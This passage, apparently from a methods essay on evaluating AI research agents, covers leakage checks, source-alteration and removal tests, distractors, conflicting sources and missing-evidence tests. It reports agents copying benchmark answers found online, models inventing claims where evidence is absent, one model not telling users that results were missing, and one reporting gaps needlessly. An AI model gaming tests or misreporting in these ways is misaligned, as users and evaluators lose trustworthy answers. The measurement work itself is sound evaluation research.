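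The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied builds a broader checklist by pooling candidate items and merging duplicates, so it doesn't depend on one expert's selection. *DREAM* goes further and uses no reference report. Instead, an agent researches each question and writes the checklist from what it finds. Annotators rated these items 0.92 out of 1 on average for relevance, clarity and ease of verification, compared with 0.79 for items from a model without tools.

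In an oracle test, the evaluator would have to trace the extra items to the bundle, just like the other items. Generating all the items from the bundle would avoid both this step and the dependence on one expert's text, but someone would still have to decide which of the many facts in a hundred papers a good report needs.

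## Checking for leakage

Leakage is any route to a good score other than using the supplied sources. A fact in the bundle can also reach the report because the model remembers it from training or because the request reveals it. The finished report seldom shows where the writer got a fact, so each route needs its own test.

### When the model can answer unaided

DeR²'s annotators tried to keep only questions that a model couldn't answer from memory. They asked an offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, each question three times and required all three answers to be wrong. They then gave it the key concepts and required at least one right and one wrong answer in three more attempts. Reviewers repeated these checks. Yet the 14 models tested in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* averaged 55.9% closed-book, with scores from 49.3% to 65.8%.

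Three trials are too few to show that a model can't answer a question. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time will fail all three trials with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally common before filtering, the questions that passed the filter would have an average success rate of 20%. Annotators could also edit a question and try again, which gave it more chances to pass by luck. But these two effects are unlikely to account for a score of 56%.

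Newer models may have been trained on the source papers, which date from 2023 to 2025, or they may reason better than the filter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. But DeepSeek-V3.1, which the same company released only months later, already scored 52.2%. That would be a very large jump, since the filter model failed every question three times.

Lenient grading may explain some of the rest. The annotators recorded whether the filter model's answers were right, but a judge model graded the published runs and may have accepted answers the annotators would have rejected. In the closed-book run, five of the models used only about 28% of the required concepts, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

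Running the filter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, through the benchmark's own prompt and judge would help separate these explanations. If it also scored about 50%, the grading would be the likely cause. If it scored near 20%, the small number of trials could explain that score, and newer models' memory or reasoning would have to explain the rest. The published results can't settle this because the filter model isn't among the 14 models.

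A question that one model fails closed-book may be easy for the next model, or even for the same model on another run. Evaluators should repeat the closed-book run for every model they score, including new versions of old ones, and whenever they change the prompt or the judge. If they drop the questions that a model answers unaided, they need new runs to measure its closed-book score on the rest, because some of its failures were due to chance.

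A result showing little leakage can quickly go out of date. In 2025, GPT-4.1 answered under 4% of *BrowseComp-Plus* questions without documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six newer models averaged 26.1% without tools, and that MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%. Part of the rise is because the later figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.

### Reference text in the training data or the bundle

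Keeping a checklist private doesn't help much if the survey behind it is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the precaution each one defeats. Holding back the test questions prevents only direct contamination, in which the questions enter the training data. It doesn't prevent derivative contamination, in which the model has trained on the documents used to write the questions, such as the survey behind a checklist.

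The usual defence is to use newer material. *DeepScholar-Bench* took its tasks from papers posted after the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and excluded papers with more than one version because a model might have seen an earlier one. This guards against leakage when testing Llama 4, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen the papers. It also covers only the text of the related-work section. The facts in that section come from older papers, which the model may have memorised.

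A benchmark must use new facts to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Reviewers searched for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if those pages could replace all its recent sources. The builders also left out widely reported events, which developers might have added to a model in a late update. Every model scored below 2% without tools. People with a search engine solved 31% of these questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research.

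A survey with a hundred references rarely cites only new sources. An evaluator can instead label each checklist item with the date of the earliest paper that states it, then compare closed-book coverage of items dated before and after the model's training cutoff. Higher coverage of the older items suggests memorization, though older facts may also be easier to guess.

Text derived from the survey can also get into the bundle. A follow-up paper by the same authors might repeat its main table, or a download script might fetch the survey itself by mistake. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a text-matching rule that an evaluator could adapt. The rule flagged a test question if search results contained the exact answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of 513 questions, whereas 25.3% had the correct answer somewhere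 in the results. A short answer can appear on a page by coincidence, so the 25.3% figure alone would overstate the problem.

To check a bundle, the evaluator would search for long word sequences that a document shares with the survey or its checklist, and read the matches. This search won't find paraphrases, but tracing checklist items to their sources, as described earlier, also shows how many items each document supports. If one paper out of a hundred supports 60 of the 200 items, someone should read it before the test begins.

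### Hints in the request and the choice of papers

Zhang and colleagues discarded tasks whose instructions revealed the checklist, but some overlap is hard to avoid. The instructions in one of their examples tell the writer to sort methods for efficient reasoning into three groups: shortening the model's reasoning, developing small reasoning models and speeding up decoding. A writer could satisfy a checklist item that only required naming these groups by repeating the request. An item that required a particular method to appear in the correct group would still test whether the writer had classified that method correctly.

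The evaluator can test for leakage with little effort by giving the judge the request in place of a report. If the judge marks an item as covered, a writer could get credit for it by copying the request. To find items that a model can infer from the request, the evaluator can compare two closed-book runs, one with the full request and one with only its general question.

Hints can also affect citation scores. When calculating claim coverage, *DeepScholar-Bench* treats the abstract in the request as a source cited by every sentence. A sentence that only restates the abstract can therefore count as fully supported, even if no retrieved paper supports it.

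The choice of papers also leaks information. With the oracle references in *DeepScholar-Bench*, the writer doesn't have to work out which papers matter, and this may account for some of the rise in nugget coverage. In a larger bundle, the writer can guess how much attention the expert gave each topic from the number of papers on it.

An evaluator can estimate the effect by supplying only the papers' titles. Suppose a model covers 20% of the checklist closed-book, 32% with the titles and 45% with the full texts. The titles alone then account for 12 of the 25 percentage points gained. Some of those 12 points would come from memory, because a title can prompt a model to recall a paper from its training data.

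Bibliographies often include earlier surveys, and one may already contain much of the classification scheme the writer is supposed to develop. Using it is normal research practice, but the structure score is then a poor measure of the writer's ability to organise material. The evaluator can rerun the test without the earlier surveys. Removing the same number of ordinary papers in another run would show how much of any drop in the score comes from having fewer sources.

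### Answers on the open web

With live search, an agent can find the reference report or the benchmark's answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three Perplexity agents on three question-answering benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the dataset's.

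To check whether these copies raised the scores, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the effect on the whole benchmark is about half a point, which could matter only in a very close ranking. But blocking one site doesn't remove every copy. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on two of the three benchmarks, although this limit can remove useful new pages as well as leaked answers.

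Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found much more leakage on medical exam questions, which many websites reproduce. They distinguished three levels:

| What the agent retrieves | How they detected it |
|---|---|
| A link to a page likely to hold the benchmark | Matching web addresses against known sites and dataset names |
| The question or its surrounding context, without the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
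| The question with its answer | A judge model reading the retrieved text |

Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Gemini's research agent visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a similar benchmark. The agent scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so those 60 leaks can't have added much to its score. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both how often answers leak and how much the leaks raise the score.

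The paper's abstract reports inflation of up to 4%. This figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which Tongyi scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those without suspicious links. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149, so copying the detected answers could have added at most two percentage points. The same comparison gives a negative figure on MedMCQA, where the agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on questions without suspicious links. Hard questions may lead to longer searches and so more chances of finding a suspicious link. Blocking the source and repeating the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, is a better way to measure inflation.

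A research report needs a similar check. The evaluator saves every query, web address and retrieved page, then searches them for the reference report, its other versions and text copied from it. For each affected task, the evaluator reruns the agent with those pages blocked, and also reruns it without the block to measure how much the score varies by chance. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of leakage occurs during a particular run, so the benchmark's builders can't rule it out in advance. They also don't consider telling the model not to look for answers a safeguard, because it depends on the model obeying.

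### Altering facts in the documents

The most direct way to test whether a writer uses its sources is to change them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the principle. If a model relied on a cited document for a statement, altering the relevant information should change the statement or the way the model arrived at it. For a report, the test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the writer reported correctly and that don't appear in the request. Numbers, dates and names are the easiest to check.
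2. Replace each fact with a plausible false value everywhere in the bundle, including titles, tables and other papers that quote it.
3. Run the writer several times with the altered bundle and several times with the original.
4. Count how often the report gives the new value, the original value, both or neither.

If the new value appears in the output, the writer followed the source, whereas the original value suggests that it relied on memory, provided that no copy of that value remains in the bundle. The runs with the unaltered bundle show how often the writer omits or changes the fact even when the source hasn't been edited.

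*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied a similar test to six small models answering questions from five retrieved passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with about 15 billion parameters. It's unclear whether this trend continues in today's much larger models.

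The first version of the altered passages left the original values in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the date as 2029, so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates at which models kept the original values. The rate also varied with the size of the change. Qwen2.5-14B kept the original date for 8.5% of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and for 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away.

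In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered value and the original, and added that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. An evaluator should count such answers separately, because they show that the model read the source, and a good research assistant should point out the conflict.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) avoids part of this problem by putting a different invented value in each of two copies of a document. If a writer gives the same answer for both copies, it isn't using that part of the document. Invented names and dates are also less likely to contradict something the model learned in training, unless the fact is famous.

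Checking citations cannot replace this test. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited sources for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. If the bundle is unaltered, the cited source may well support a claim from memory, so a citation check would find nothing wrong.

Citations can be unreliable even when the answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took four words from a model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage the model hadn't cited. On four datasets, the citation moved to that passage for 2.9% to 14.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims.

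Their study also shows why an edit test needs an unedited control. In another version, they added the words to passages chosen because the model had already cited them for a different sentence. The citation rate was therefore 100% before the edit, and it was 79% to 90% afterward. Without the unedited rate for comparison, the second figure would look like a huge effect of the added words.

### Removing documents

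Removing a document is easier than altering it because the evaluator doesn't have to invent a false value. After removing it, the evaluator checks whether the facts it supported still appear in the report. If a fact still appears but has no source left in the bundle, the writer probably remembered it or worked it out.

The evaluator has to remove every document that states the fact. When several passages contain it, removing one may change nothing, even if the model had been reading that passage. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a weak way to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measured changes in the probability of the original answer instead of having the model write a new one, but the same problem applies.

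The opposite error is possible too, because removing an irrelevant document can change the output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two right documents out of ten. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

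*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) controls for such variation. The researchers removed news articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 forecasting questions and also reran the original prompts. Testing reports this way requires several runs of both the altered and the original prompts, because a writer that covers only some of the checklist will include different facts each time.

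Even after the supporting documents are carefully removed, the questions a model still answers correctly may understate what it knows. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models averaged 26.1% without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection with all the supporting documents taken out. The irrelevant results seem to have led them away from answers they could have given unaided.

### Why subtracting the closed-book score is unsafe

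The score with documents minus the closed-book score measures how much supplying the documents helped overall. It doesn't measure how much of the report came from them, because a writer can take facts from the documents that it could have produced without them, and having the documents can also make it leave out such facts.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 40 checklist items, each a number stated in exactly one paper. The model gets 16 right closed-book and 24 right with the bundle. The evaluator then alters those 24 numbers in the bundle and runs the model again.

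| | Known closed-book | Not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Right with the original bundle | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| New value after alteration | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Original value after alteration | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither value after alteration | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Subtraction gives 24 − 16 = 8, which suggests that only a third of the correct items came from the bundle. In the altered run, however, the writer followed the bundle on 18 of the 24. The gain of eight is the 12 items that the documents added minus four known items that the writer left out once it had the documents. Subtraction also doesn't credit the documents for the eight known items on which the writer followed the altered source.

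The real figures from Abbas and colleagues show a similar gap. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims. Subtraction would attribute the other 205, or 48%, to the passages. When the passages contained altered values, the model followed them for 390 of the 425 claims, or 92%, including 191 of the 220 whose original values it could produce without passages. This shows that a model's ability to produce a value without passages is poor evidence that it answered from memory when given them. It doesn't prove that the model would have relied on passages that agreed with its memory, since either source would then have given the same answer.

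Subtracting the closed-book score can also overstate how much the documents contributed. If a title prompts the model to recall a paper's results from memory, the whole gain appears to come from reading. Xia's ratio of two gains has the same limitation because both gains are measured by subtracting that score, so a ratio of 66% doesn't mean that 66% of the answers came from the documents.

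## Testing with inputs as messy as real search results

A bundle can support every checklist item and leak nothing, yet still be far tidier than what a research agent finds. Whoever built it has already removed the useless pages, decided which publishers to trust and made sure that nothing essential is missing. With real search results, the writer has to do much of that work itself.

| What the oracle context removes | Skill that goes untested |
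|---|---|
| Irrelevant pages, and pages on the right topic that don't help | Picking out the useful ones |
| Copies of the same claim on several pages | Counting them as one piece of evidence |
| Outdated or conflicting sources | Working out which is right, or reporting the disagreement |
| Unreliable publishers | Giving their claims less weight |
| Gaps in the evidence | Admitting that something is missing |
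| The decision to stop reading | Checking further after a plausible answer turns up |

An evaluator can restore most of these one at a time, and the average loss of 11.7 points from distractors in DeR² suggests that doing so is worthwhile. The exception is the decision to stop reading, because a writer with a fixed bundle usually has every page in its prompt from the start.

### What extra pages cost when search finds everything

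Imperfect search can hurt a writer by missing pages the writer needs or adding pages it doesn't. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two losses separately. Its benchmark, from October, has 15,000 questions that annotators wrote about 5,859 PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. A third of the questions concern charts, a third tables, and a third pages that mix text with other elements. For nearly every question, the annotators marked the pages that support the answer, called gold pages.

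Nine models answered 1,452 test questions from page images. In one condition they saw the gold pages, in another the three pages that a retriever ranked highest in the same PDF, and in a third the whole PDF. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | Whole PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
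| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |

All nine models did worse with retrieved pages than with gold pages. To find out why, Sourati and colleagues set aside the chart questions, whose PDFs have only one page, and divided the rest into 886 questions for which the retriever had returned every gold page and 153 for which it had missed at least one.

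The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points below their gold-page scores when a gold page was missing, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points below when every gold page was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 even with every gold page present. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so a check of only which page the model cited would have missed them.

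The extra pages are the likely cause of the gap, because both conditions used the same prompt and image resolution, and the gap disappeared on the chart questions, where both conditions showed the same page. The contrast between developers is less certain, because the Gemini models date from 2025, are much older than the others, and were tested with a different retriever, so their extra pages were different.

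The overall gap $G$ between gold and retrieved pages is a weighted average of the two kinds of loss:

$$G = m\,G_{\text{miss}} + (1 - m)\,G_{\text{complete}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of questions with a missing gold page, and the other two terms are the average losses on questions with and without a missing page. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 8.0 points, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 10.3. Missed pages accounted for 5.1 points (63%) and distraction for the other 2.9. If the retriever missed pages on about 15% of questions, as in the split above, GPT-5.4 lost about 35 points on those questions and about 3 on the others.

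This split probably understates distraction. When a gold page is missing, the model still receives wrong pages, and it may take an answer from one of them instead of reporting that the answer wasn't there.

Supplying the whole PDF ensures that no gold page is left out, but it adds far more noise, since gold pages typically make up less than 2% of a long document. Only the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra clearly did better with the whole PDF than with three retrieved pages. On documents of more than 100 pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.5 points lower with the whole PDF.

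The format of the sources also affects accuracy. When Sourati and colleagues added the annotators' transcriptions of the tables to the gold pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. Converting PDFs to clean text for the bundle therefore removes a difficulty that an agent may face in use.

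### When ordinary search beats the oracle

Every model in VELD-QA scored highest in the gold-page condition, but ordinary retrieval can beat an oracle, as it did on Xia's synthetic questions. In *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) took programmers' questions from Stack Overflow and had GPT-4o list the nuggets in each accepted answer. Five models answered each question from 20 retrieved chunks of documentation and code. In the ordinary condition, a program searched with the question, combined the results of four retrievers and reranked them. In the oracle condition, it searched with the nuggets.

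The models usually answered better with the oracle. On one of the five topics, the image-recognition software Yolo, two models did better with ordinary search and reranking, while the other three did better with the oracle. GPT-4.1 covered 68.4% of the nuggets with ordinary search and reranking and 66.7% with the oracle, and GPT-4.1 mini covered 67.9% and 66.7%.

The 1.7-point lead could easily be chance. It amounts to only three or four nuggets, because the topic has 57 questions with about 3.5 nuggets each. GPT-4.1 also scored 64.7% with no documents, so neither set of sources had much to add. Still, this oracle was far from perfect. Its 20 chunks supported only 87.6% of the nuggets on average, although every nugget had support somewhere in the collection.

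The labels can also be incomplete. GPT-4o judged only the chunks that at least one search had ranked near the top, so a useful chunk that every search ranked low has no label. An expert checked 60 chunks labelled as supporting a nugget and found 71.7% relevant, 11.7% partly relevant and 16.6% irrelevant. Nobody checked the rejected chunks for overlooked support, which would have taken much longer. Human annotators leave similar gaps when they stop at the first page that answers the question.

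An evaluator can find many of these gaps by looking at questions where ordinary search beats the oracle and reading the unlabelled sources the writer cited. Any source that supports a checklist item belongs in the bundle.

### Adding distractors in measured doses

For a test of distraction, the evaluator starts with the clean bundle and adds unhelpful pages in steps:

1. Run the agent's own searches for each request and save the results. Label a sample of the pages as useful, on topic but unhelpful, or irrelevant, to learn the usual mix.
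2. Discard any page that supports a checklist item, since it would help the writer.
3. Build bundles with, for example, 0, 10, 20 and 40 distractors, so that each one contains all the pages of the one before.
4. Give every writer the same bundles in the same few random orders, and repeat the runs.
5. Report coverage, precision and citation support at each dose, because a writer may respond to noise by leaving facts out or by getting them wrong.

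Hsia and colleagues use a variation that works well with a real agent's results. They compare a model's answers from all the retrieved passages with its answers from only the gold passages among them. The retriever misses the same passages in both conditions, so those misses can't explain a difference in the answers.

Deliberately written distractors can be much harder than real ones. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the question. They removed distractors that turned out to help. The table shows scores on two sets of questions that require several documents.

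| Model and questions | Clean | Random document | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

On Musique, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled random documents better than gpt-oss-120b but handled the written distractors far worse. A model's performance with one type of noise is therefore a poor predictor of its performance with another. These models are from 2025, so the figures themselves may not hold for current ones.

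The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" comes from a small DeepSeek model and depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged its 11 scores. They used a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and one of the model's scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop is about 45%.

Distractors written for a test need to be checked for wrong answers and for a style that gives them away. If a distractor states a wrong answer, the test measures how the synthesis model handles conflicting sources, which is a different skill. If a model wrote the distractors and people wrote the real sources, the distractors may be easy to spot by their style. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with 25 generated distractors per task, includes an audit of whether they can be told apart from the real sources.

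### Collections with noise built in

Some benchmarks already include noisy inputs. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built a separate collection of web pages for each of 100 report requests, half in English and half in Chinese. Volunteers provided files such as documents, images and videos, and a model derived two sets of search terms from them, one leading towards the answer and the other only towards the general subject.

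Pages from the first set became supportive pages, which people had checked for the necessary evidence, or distractors, which were outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. Pages from the second set were background noise. Each collection comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Every size includes all the supportive pages, so a lower score on a larger collection can't be due to missing evidence.

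In the published tests, the agent had to search the collection, so the scores combine retrieval and synthesis. These are Claude Sonnet 4's results in percent:

| Measure | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the collection that the report covered | 55.3 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| Required sources that it cited | 64.7 | 54.8 | 48.5 |
| Claims that their sources supported | 87.0 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
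| Instructions that it followed | 87.4 | 89.2 | 88.5 |

More noise mainly made the reports less complete. They followed the request's instructions just as well, so a reader might not have noticed what was missing. But the larger collections contain more distractors, more background pages and more text, so the table can't show which of these made the reports less complete.

A smaller experiment on 20 tasks separates some of the causes. Removing the distractors raised every model's score. Without the supportive pages, the agent scored about the same as it did with no collection, which suggests that the remaining pages contained no overlooked evidence. To test synthesis alone, an evaluator could put a whole collection in the writer's prompt, at least for the smaller collections.

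### Conflicting sources

A fixed bundle can hide most of the harm that a false source does to an agent. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026) asks for something that no truthful document states outright, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine several records, and two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The test then adds one ordinary-looking summary that names a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 solved this many tasks:

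| How GPT-5.4 got the evidence | Without the false summary | With it |
|---|---|---|
| By searching | 81 | 12 |
| All the records in the prompt | 100 | 91 |

An evaluator who saw only the second row would conclude that GPT-5.4 copes well with a false source. When the agent searched, it always found at least one truthful record. But when the summary was present, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45.

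Early stopping may not be the only cause, because supplying the records also removed the unrelated pages in the collection. In two of the three search logs that the paper examines closely, the agent gave the false answer even after seeing records that refuted it.

The same method can test whether a writer takes account of the publisher. When the researchers presented the false claim as a trade magazine's review, the agent adopted the false answer in 84% of the tasks it had solved without the summary. The rate was 83% for an official audit report and 54% for an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more cautiously, so the publisher may not explain the whole difference.

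#### Building and scoring conflicting pairs

To make a conflicting pair for a report, the evaluator keeps the source that states a checklist item and adds another that contradicts it. In the alteration test for leakage, the evaluator must instead remove the original value from the bundle. The two sources in a conflicting pair must disagree about the same thing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts contradictory facts, significantly different figures and opposing positions as conflicts, but not differences in wording or detail. Two population figures for different years don't conflict either, as long as the report gives the years.

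Real pairs are available too. The reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) record whether independent public sources agree or disagree, or whether there is only one source. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

Liu and colleagues split a response into claims and label every source as supporting each claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Their first score is the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict. If four of six claims are in this position, the score is 0.67. The second score averages a ratio over all the claims:

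$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

$D^+$ is the set of sources that support the claim, and $D^-$ is the set that contradicts it. Lower scores are better. A source that backs only part of a claim counts as supporting it, which rewards qualified statements. A source about severe allergies contradicts "Everyone should get vaccinated" but not a claim that mentions that exception.

On 100 contested questions, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers had sources on both sides. Prompts that called for more balance lowered this only to 50%.

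These scores suit questions on which informed people disagree. When one source is out of date, a report that plainly states the current figure would get a worse score because the old page contradicts it. In these cases, the evaluator can record whether the report gives the right value, the wrong one, or both with an explanation.

### Bundles with a key source removed

Removing documents, as in the test for leakage, can also show whether a writer reports that evidence is missing. The evaluator checks what appears in the report in place of the missing fact. If the evidence is spread over a few pages, the evaluator can follow an example from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which hides half of the evidence pages and cuts the others at the midpoint so that nothing useful remains.

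A report's bundle usually covers only part of the request. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions and reference material that often answered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't answer, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gap cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The evaluator should run the test with and without such an instruction, because the results without it show what models do by default, not what they can do.

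With the instruction, the remaining errors were subtler. For example, the material might mention that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model would answer with a flat "no". A stronger judge found added claims like this in 17% of the parts that Claude Haiku answered from the material and 19% of those that Llama did. The study had only 30 cases, and Mohammadi and the judge often disagreed about these added claims.

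Ordinary faithfulness scores don't work here. RAGAS, a common metric, scored all 20 responses Mohammadi checked below full marks, including five with no unsupported claims. It counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. The judge needs separate verdicts for an admitted gap, a gap filled with a false claim, and a gap filled correctly from memory. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) doesn't count a verdict without evidence as a definite error, because the model may have answered correctly from memory.

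The test also has to include the complete bundle, or a writer could score well by reporting gaps everywhere. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, most models usually recognised when the evidence was insufficient. But GPT-6 Astra also reported insufficient evidence in 38.8% of runs on one group of answerable questions, mostly without looking at an image.

Asking a model separately whether anything is missing doesn't replace the test. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a log showed that a search had never returned its results. GPT-5.5 identified the missing data every time it was asked directly, but in 200 ordinary reports it never told the user that the answer wasn't available yet. When the prompt stressed honesty, 98% of the reports mentioned the problem but still answered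 from the older, incomplete results.

### Is artificial noise like the web's?

*DRNOISE* gives some support to the objection that these test inputs don't resemble real search results. In its main test, only the false answer is stated outright in a document, whereas on the web the true answer is often stated outright too. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer raised GPT-5.4's score with the false summary from 12 to 63. The benchmark's largest drops therefore apply to questions where the true answer has to be pieced together while a false one is stated outright.

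The best way to test artificial noise is to compare it directly with the web. Xie and colleagues gave two models live search in place of the stored collection on some of the English tasks. The overall score went from 48.3 to 48.0 for Qwen3-235B and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xie and colleagues conclude that the collection is a reliable substitute for web search, and point out that the reports cited nearly the same number of required sources with either one.

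No component of Gemini's score changed by more than four points. But Qwen's citation of required sources fell from 36.3% to 28.0%, while its coverage of facts from the collection rose from 33.2% to 38.5%. Such changes largely cancelled out in the average. Qwen may have found the same facts on other pages, which would lower the citation score without making the report worse. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two models on part of a benchmark, which isn't enough to settle the question.

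The purpose of the test determines how realistic the noise has to be. Artificial pairs can show which of two writers is more easily misled by an outdated page. To estimate how often users would meet the problem, the evaluator also needs to know how common such pages are in real results. If 5% of checklist items have a contradicting page among the agent's saved results, and the writer gets 40% of conflicting pairs wrong, conflicts would cause errors in about 2% of the items. This estimate assumes the artificial pairs are as hard as real ones, which the evaluator can check by also testing the writer on some pairs from the saved results.

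## Tracing a live agent's failures to search or to writing

The tests so far fix the sources before the writer starts. An evaluator can also let the agent search as usual, save everything it finds, and afterwards sort its failures into those of search and those of writing. This lets the agent use what it reads to decide what to search for next, which a fixed bundle prevents.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

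*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of six agents on the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*, for which people had already marked the gold documents. Each agent used a different open-weight model, but all had the same workflow and retriever. Each search returned excerpts of up to 512 tokens from five documents in a fixed collection, and the agent could then open the full text.

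Let $G$ be the gold documents for a question and $F$ the documents that the agent's searches returned. A wrong answer is a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document, and a utilization gap if it found at least one:

$$\text{retrieval gap: } F \cap G = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{utilization gap: } F \cap G \neq \varnothing$$

GPT-4o judged whether each answer was right, but the split needs no judge model because a program can make it by comparing document identifiers. The results in the table are percentages, except for the number of searches.

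| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 9.8 | 14 |

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the agents, but less than half (48.0%) for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose errors were mostly retrieval gaps, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with nearly identical scores can need opposite fixes.

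The contrast may be smaller than it sounds. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call DeepSeek the most balanced agent, which suggests its share is near the low end of the range. If it was 51.6%, the two agents differ by 3.6 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size with about 260 errors each.

The counts also give a rough idea of what each fix could gain. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) writes the probability of a correct answer as the probability of retrieving the gold evidence, $R$, times the probability of then using it correctly, $U$:

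$$P(\text{correct}) = P(R) \times P(U \mid R)$$

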